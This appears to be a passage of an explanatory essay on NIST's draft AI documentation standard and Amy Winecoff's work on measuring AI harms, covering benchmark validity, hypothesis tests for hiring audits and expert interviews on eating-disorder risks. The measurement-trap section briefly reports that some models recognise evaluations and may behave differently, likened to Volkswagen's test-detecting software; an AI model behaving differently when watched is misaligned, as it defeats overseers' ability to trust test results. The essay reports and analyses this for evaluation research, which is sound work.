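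| Clarify what "robustness" means | Has an optional field that covers both changed conditions and deliberate attacks |
| Disclose any overlap between training and test data | Has no specific field for this |
| Give more practical advice on priorities, resources and updates | Advises organisations to fit the work to their resources and document throughout development, but sets no timetable |

The matches do not show that CDT influenced the draft, because NIST invited comments from anyone and other organisations may have asked for the same things.

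The draft's practical advice also resembles Winecoff's. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that leaders provide time and money for documentation and consider it in performance reviews and pay. They suggest appointing "documentarians" to coordinate the work but not do all of it, because engineers know things a coordinator does not.

The draft template covers only the model, which it defines as the architecture and the parameters (the numbers learned in training). A separate filter that checks the model's output is therefore outside the template, even if the supplier always sells the two together. Amironesei and Dunietz write that NIST found no principled way to include some of these components without including whole systems, and they ask reviewers for suggestions. For the hospital, the documentation could therefore leave out the filter that stops a summary from giving an invented dose.

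### What a supplier could leave out

A standard that requires little is easy to adopt, but the resulting documentation may not be very informative. The draft's basic template for models has eight main fields but requires only one, which must contain enough information to identify the model. Amironesei and Dunietz kept the template flexible so that it would suit every kind of organisation.

They also provide a more detailed version, called a default profile. It requires a short description of the model, a version number for the document and, if outsiders can use the model under particular terms, its licence. A few other items are compulsory in certain circumstances. Test results are only recommended, so a supplier could meet the standard without publishing any.

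The profile for datasets is stricter than the one for models. If people have publicly traced harm to a dataset or a similar one, the documentation must include an analysis of the dataset's risks. The profile for models only recommends such an analysis in the same circumstances. It is hard to see why the rule for models should be weaker, since models are closer to the products that people use.

Flexibility has advantages. Anyone may write a profile for a particular field, which can add requirements but cannot remove the basic ones. A healthcare profile could require suppliers to report tests on clinical notes. An organisation that certifies documents could also require fields that the standard only recommends. This is close to the fixed structure with interchangeable modules that Winecoff and Bogen describe.

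The draft would also make documents somewhat easier to compare, because a supplier that publishes information covered by a field must put it in that field or refer to it there. The hospital could see at once that one of two suppliers' documents has no section on evaluation. But suppliers may fill most fields with ordinary prose and choose their own tests, so the hospital might find both sets of results and still not know which model was better. Separate profiles for different sectors or countries could make comparison harder still.

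A voluntary standard with many optional fields may also lead to documentation with many blanks, much like the Hugging Face model cards of 2022. A standard could make omissions easier to see, but that would help only if customers looked for them and were willing to buy from someone else.

### Trade secrets and tiers of disclosure

Software companies wanted more control over what they publish. BSA (2025), a business software trade association, asked NIST to adopt a tiered approach to documentation, protect sensitive proprietary information and align the standard with existing transparency efforts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, praised NIST's commitment to a science-based process.

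There is a good case for tiered documentation, which gives different audiences different amounts of detail. A regulator might need a list of training settings, but a patient does not. Some details could help a competitor copy a product or an attacker break it, and a description of a medical dataset could expose the people in it. Winecoff and Bogen also think different readers need different documents, though more for usefulness than for secrecy.

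In the July draft, Amironesei and Dunietz accept much of this argument. They advise organisations to leave private and proprietary information out of public documents, and expect customers, business partners and regulators to receive more information than the public. They may not have been responding to BSA's comments, because the September outline already described separate reports for general readers, privacy specialists and engineers.

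The company decides what belongs in each tier, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether it is withholding information to protect a real trade secret or to avoid publishing a poor test result. Under the draft, a supplier that keeps a training dataset secret should describe the characteristics readers are likely to need, but only "to the extent consistent with" its own objectives.

The draft also sets requirements only for the public tier, so the hospital would have to negotiate for anything more. A large hospital group might get test results and a contact among the supplier's engineers written into its contract, while a small clinic buying the same model might have to rely on the public document.

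## How did Winecoff propose to identify and measure AI harms?

A clinic that gets a supplier's test results still needs to know whether the tests measured anything it cares about. Winecoff addressed this problem in *Trustworthy AI Needs Trustworthy Measurements*, a report she co-wrote for CDT in 2024 in response to the launch of NIST's US AI Safety Institute. In her interview with Siegel Family Endowment, she says that companies want predictability and that the institute could help define the practices they adopt. If the institute chose a poor test, many companies would presumably use it.

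### Constructs, validity and reliability

Winecoff bases her argument on psychology, where researchers often study "constructs", things such as sadness that nobody can observe directly. When she researched emotion, she sometimes asked people to rate on a scale of one to five how sad or scared a picture made them feel. Brain signals would not have given a definitive answer, because no signal necessarily means that a person is sad. Researchers have to choose a measurable stand-in for the construct and be open about its flaws. She thinks the same applies to qualities such as fairness in AI.

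A measure has construct validity if it captures the quality that researchers want to measure. Winecoff's example is teacher quality. A school could ask students how much they like each teacher, but many students prefer less challenging teachers, and they may love one who shows films all the time. A measure should also be reliable, which means that it gives similar results when someone repeats it under similar conditions. The teacher who shows films might get the highest ratings every term, which would make the ratings reliable but no more valid. AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, can also produce consistent scores without measuring the quality that researchers want to measure.

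She suggests starting with a "sniff test", which means reading the questions and looking for obvious failures. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues did this for fairness benchmarks. Some of these compare the probabilities a language model assigns to different words. If "mother" gets a higher probability than "father" in a sentence about someone cooking dinner for the children, the model may have absorbed a social bias. But one item contrasts a civil servant who is a bureaucrat at heart with one who is a beekeeper at heart. No common stereotype contrasts bureaucrats with beekeepers, so the answer has nothing to do with fairness.

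Flawed benchmark items can make a model look less biased than it is. Suppose a benchmark has 100 sentence pairs, 40 of them meaningless, and a model prefers the stereotype in all 60 of the others. If its preferences on the meaningless pairs split evenly, it will score 80% for choosing the stereotype, even though it did so in 100% of the meaningful pairs.

Even a benchmark containing only plausible stereotypes may be a poor guide to how a product treats people. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) argues more broadly that people disagree about what the concepts being tested mean, even within one culture, so it is hard to know what a test measures, let alone whether it is valid. Better statistics won't end that disagreement. For example, someone who wants equal outcomes won't be satisfied by a careful measurement of equal access.

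### From accuracy to outcomes

Winecoff uses the example of résumé-screening software to illustrate the gap between a model and its effects. An auditor could ask whether the software identifies good candidates as accurately among women as among men, but accuracy is a convenient substitute for something harder to observe. The auditor could instead ask whether companies that used the software were as likely to hire women as men.

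The two questions can have different answers. The software could be equally accurate for both sexes and recommend 50 men and 50 women, but show 15 men among the first 20 names. A recruiter who stopped reading after 20 would see three times as many men as women, which would be unfair even though the accuracy figures were correct. Winecoff gives user interfaces and connections to other companies' software as examples of things outside the model that can change its effects.

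That is why she and Bogen favour a sociotechnical approach, which means studying an AI system together with the people, organisations and setting around it. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a CDT report to which Winecoff contributed, asks assessors to consider how systems might interact unexpectedly with people, other processes and one another. *Reality Check* (2025) similarly argues that benchmarks measure how a system performs on a computer, such as how often it answers accurately, and that researchers need further tests to learn whether its summaries are of any value to users.

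Outcomes are also an imperfect measure. If a company hires fewer women after installing the software, the cause might be its interviewers or a change in who applied. An auditor who waits for hiring figures will find the harm only after it has happened. Accuracy tests are quicker and can show that the model is at fault, so there is a good case for measuring both, but a good result on one does not imply a good result on the other. *Stanford HAI's Validating Claims About AI* criticizes the use of benchmark scores for the same reason, since people now treat them as a proxy for usefulness, often without enough evidence.

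In *Assessing AI*, Bogen arranges assessments from broad to narrow. For the résumé software, the broadest kind might ask recruiters and rejected applicants what went wrong, without limiting them to known harms. A narrower one would work through an existing list, and the next would investigate a single harm, such as discrimination against disabled applicants. The narrowest would compare one number with a fixed limit. Narrow tests are good at forcing a decision, but they cannot find a harm that nobody thought to measure, and Bogen advises against letting them displace broader inquiry. She also wants evaluators to decide what result would worry them before they run the test, so that a company can't look at the number first and then declare it acceptable.

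### Testing a hiring algorithm for bias

Winecoff and Bogen wrote about the narrow end of this range in *Hypothesis Testing for AI Audits*, which CDT published in January 2025. The announcement describes it as a guide to the basics of hypothesis testing, how auditors can apply it to AI systems and where it might fall short. Winecoff and Bogen used simulations of a hypothetical hiring algorithm to show how a test can help detect bias. Simulation suits this purpose because the people who write it decide how biased the algorithm is, so they can check the test's result against a known answer, which auditors don't have in a real audit.

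Hiring algorithms typically break a résumé, questionnaire answers or a recorded video into data points and recommend which applicants should advance (Raghavan and Kim, 2026, *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*). Outside firms often develop them, using models trained on historical data.

The figures that follow are a separate illustration and do not come from Winecoff and Bogen's guide. Suppose an algorithm selects 60 of 200 applicants from group A and 44 of 200 from group B, or 30% and 22%. The auditor starts from a null hypothesis, in this case that the algorithm selects both groups at the same underlying rate. The best estimate of that shared rate is 104 out of 400, or 26%. Even then, chance would usually produce some gap between the groups. The standard error describes its typical size:

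√(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.044

Dividing the observed gap of 0.08 by the standard error gives a z of about 1.82. If the null hypothesis were true, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time. That probability is the two-sided p-value. It is above the usual cut-off of 5%, so the gap is not statistically significant.

Now suppose that ten times as many people apply and the selection rates stay the same:

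| | 200 applicants per group | 2,000 applicants per group |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 30% and 22% | 30% and 22% |
| z | about 1.82 | about 5.8 |
| Two-sided p-value | about 0.07 | less than 0.00000001 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | −0.6 to 16.6 percentage points | 5.3 to 10.7 percentage points |

Group B's chances are no worse in the larger audit, but the auditor has more evidence. The confidence interval, roughly the range of gaps compatible with the data, makes this easier to see than the p-value. The smaller audit's data are compatible with no gap, but also with a gap of 16 points. *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, 2026) covers confidence intervals before significance tests, which seems the right order for auditors to learn them.

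A company could therefore be wrong to treat the smaller audit as proof that there is no bias. If the true rates were 30% and 22%, an audit of 200 people per group would miss the difference, finding no statistically significant result, about 55% of the time. In a lecture on discrimination, Narayanan (2022) said that the null hypothesis allocates the burden of proof. In this case the burden falls on whoever suspects bias, and a company with few applicants benefits from the shortage of data.

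The opposite mistake is to treat every statistically significant gap as important. With 100,000 applicants per group, rates of 30% and 29% would give a z of about 4.9. Some people would call a one-point gap trivial, while others would point out that it amounts to 1,000 applicants. Who is right depends on what those applicants lost, whether the algorithm's criteria are relevant to the job, and whether another method would find equally good staff with a smaller gap, none of which a p-value measures.

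US regulators have a rule of thumb based on the size of the gap instead. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of possible discrimination. Group B's rate is 73% of group A's, so the rule would flag the algorithm in both audits. But the rule doesn't account for chance. If an algorithm selected three of ten applicants from one group and two of ten from another, the ratio would be 67%, even though the groups differed by only one selection.

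The auditor also has to decide which applicants to compare. *HRD's Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* describes a Stanford study of 4 million job applications, which found that a tool can pass an audit overall while systematically screening out Black and Asian candidates for specific roles. Testing each role separately would help, but it raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% cut-off, an unbiased algorithm would fail at least one about 64% of the time. Auditors can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but they will then miss more real gaps.

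All of these tests require the auditor to know which group each applicant belongs to. Collecting that information is difficult, and *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a CDT guide to which Winecoff contributed, is devoted to the subject.

### Consulting experts on eating disorders

Before researchers can test a hypothesis about a harm, they must decide which harm to look for. To identify possible harms, Winecoff and Klyman (2025), in *From Symptoms to Systems*, asked experts how generative AI could hurt people vulnerable to eating disorders. Winecoff had researched these disorders as a psychologist, and Kevin Klyman works on AI policy and mental health at Stanford.

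The first example is Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association. The association understood that Tessa could give only prewritten answers, but the technology provider had switched it to a generative model. The association shut Tessa down in 2023 after it gave weight-loss advice and people complained on social media. Testing the original chatbot would not have revealed the problem, which arose because the provider changed the system and the association did not know.

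Existing benchmarks, by contrast, could define a harm too narrowly. An early safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, covered eating disorders but only included content that promoted intentional self-harm. It excluded dieting advice and negative body image, although both are well-documented risk factors. A model could pass the benchmark and still produce the content that worries clinicians, which is a failure of construct validity.

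Winecoff and Klyman interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates for 30 to 60 minutes each. Most were psychologists, and the others included a psychiatrist, a dietitian, an activist and two people who had studied online communities at the analysis firm Graphika. The authors recruited first from their own networks and then through referrals. They named 14 of the experts, many of whom had said that being acknowledged would encourage them to take part.

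The analysis was abductive, meaning that it started from something existing theories did not explain well, in this case a mismatch between AI tests and clinicians' concerns. The tests check for explicit encouragement, while clinicians worry about subtle influences that build up. Winecoff labelled passages in the transcripts, using some labels from earlier research and adding others for new ideas. After discussing them with Klyman, she grouped related labels into seven categories. The experts then checked their quotations and commented on a draft, which the authors revised.

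| Risk category | What it covers, in general terms |
|---|---|
| Generalised health advice | Ordinary diet or exercise guidance that may be harmless to most people but not to someone vulnerable |
| Encouraging disordered behaviours | Support for clearly harmful practices |
| Supporting concealment | Help with hiding symptoms from other people |
| Creating "thinspiration" | Images or text that push people towards an idealised body |
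| Reinforcing negative self-beliefs | Agreement with a user's distorted self-criticism, or unfavourable comparisons |
| Promoting excessive focus on the body | Drawing attention to body parts or sensations |
| Perpetuating narrow views | Stereotypes about who has eating disorders, which may keep others from seeking help |

An automated filter is most likely to work on the second and third categories, at least when users state their purpose openly. The first is harder to filter because the answer may be correct. Brittany Matheson, a clinical psychologist at Stanford, said that a doughnut might be a bad breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. A chatbot usually lacks this information about the user. Clinicians can use a patient's history, tone and body language, and may respond to the worry behind a question instead of answering it.

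Matheson had also warned developers that a relaxation exercise could do harm by directing attention to particular parts of the body, a risk few people without clinical experience would think to test for. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, another of the experts, described an early version of a chatbot that asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves and praised whatever they said. Some answers reflected disordered thinking, so the praise was harmful, but a filter that checked only the chatbot's words would have missed the problem. Clinicians discovered it by reading real conversations, which is a reason to read them as well as interview experts.

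Winecoff and Klyman recommend tests that cover long conversations and repeated use, since each reply may seem harmless by itself. They want experts and people in well-established recovery to help design the tests. Safeguards should differ by category, because refusing to produce an image does not address weeks of agreement with someone's self-criticism. They also warn against blocking too much, since social media moderators who removed harmful posts also removed material that supported recovery. Another drawback is that monitoring users over time would require companies to store more personal data.

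Winecoff and Klyman acknowledge that their study cannot show how common or severe these harms are. They did not systematically test any AI system, and the screenshots in their appendix are only illustrations. They chose not to interview people about their own eating disorders, partly because the discussion might have upset them. Some of the experts knew little about AI, so the researchers explained it or discussed social media instead. Clinicians mostly see people who have become ill, and are less likely to hear from someone who asked a chatbot for diet advice and came to no harm. The experts also disagreed about whether weight-loss advice is ever more helpful than harmful.

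Other researchers have examined what the systems produce. Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for eating disorders*, compared AI text with online support and analysed its potential harms. *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition* used two short case descriptions to test whether AI could recognise a disorder and recommend suitable care. Jacobson, Lampe and Fitzsimmons-Craft (2025), in *From Skepticism to Support*, report that general-purpose systems often produce harmful content in response to prompts about eating disorders, but specialised tools developed by experts can help people at risk. Even with a precise rate of harmful answers, researchers could not work out how often harm occurs without knowing how many vulnerable people ask such questions and what happens to them afterwards.

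### The measurement trap

Even if these seven categories were turned into a good set of tests, developers might train their models to pass them, and the scores could improve more than the safety of vulnerable users. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) see this as a problem for AI oversight in general, because the same industry pressures shape both the AI systems and the measurements meant to check them.

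Winecoff's work builds on the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they will be assessed start to pursue the measure instead of the goal behind it. In AI, test results can feed directly into development. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally included several standard benchmarks in GPT-4's training data, which makes it hard to tell ability from familiarity with the test. Some models can also recognise when they are being evaluated, and may behave differently afterwards.

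Gasser and colleagues argue that replacing a benchmark that no longer works with a better one only helps temporarily. They want oversight bodies to keep checking whether their measures still track the risks, and to use several measures instead of one combined score. They also propose using evaluators with different incentives, and benchmarks that expire unless someone revalidates them.

Winecoff would probably agree with most of this. She too looks beyond the model to its effects, and she told Siegel Family Endowment that people affected by AI should help form any consensus on standards. But in her examples the measure was poor from the start, since beekeepers never had anything to do with fairness. Gasser and colleagues are more concerned with measures that worked until someone had a reason to raise the score, a failure that a single validity check before a benchmark's release would not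 catch.

Repeated checks might help. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) treats them as normal scientific practice, in which researchers refine their instruments over time, and contrasts this with static benchmarks that soon become obsolete. The proposals from Gasser and colleagues also depend on better measurement. One of their warning signs is a divergence between benchmark gains and real-world outcomes, which nobody can detect without a valid measure of those outcomes.

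Their Volkswagen example supports Winecoff on this point. The company's software recognised official emissions tests and changed the cars' performance during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. This is similar to checking whom employers hire instead of relying on a model's accuracy.

With better measures, auditors still depend on companies for data. They need employers' records to study hiring, and private conversations to study what a chatbot does to vulnerable users over several months. *Tech Policy Press' AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* recommends that audits justify their proxies and disclose who controls the data and the model. Social scientists can help justify the proxies, but disclosure usually takes a contract or a law, as does the access to company systems that Winecoff wants for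 auditors. Companies can also manipulate outcome measures. For example, a company that has to report equal hiring rates could hire more women into its worst-paid jobs.

Outsiders can judge a test's validity only if it is published, but developers can then train their models to pass it. Winecoff and Klyman add that a published test about eating disorders might show people how to obtain harmful answers. An independent body could keep the questions secret and publish only the scores, but everyone else would then have to trust that the questions were good.
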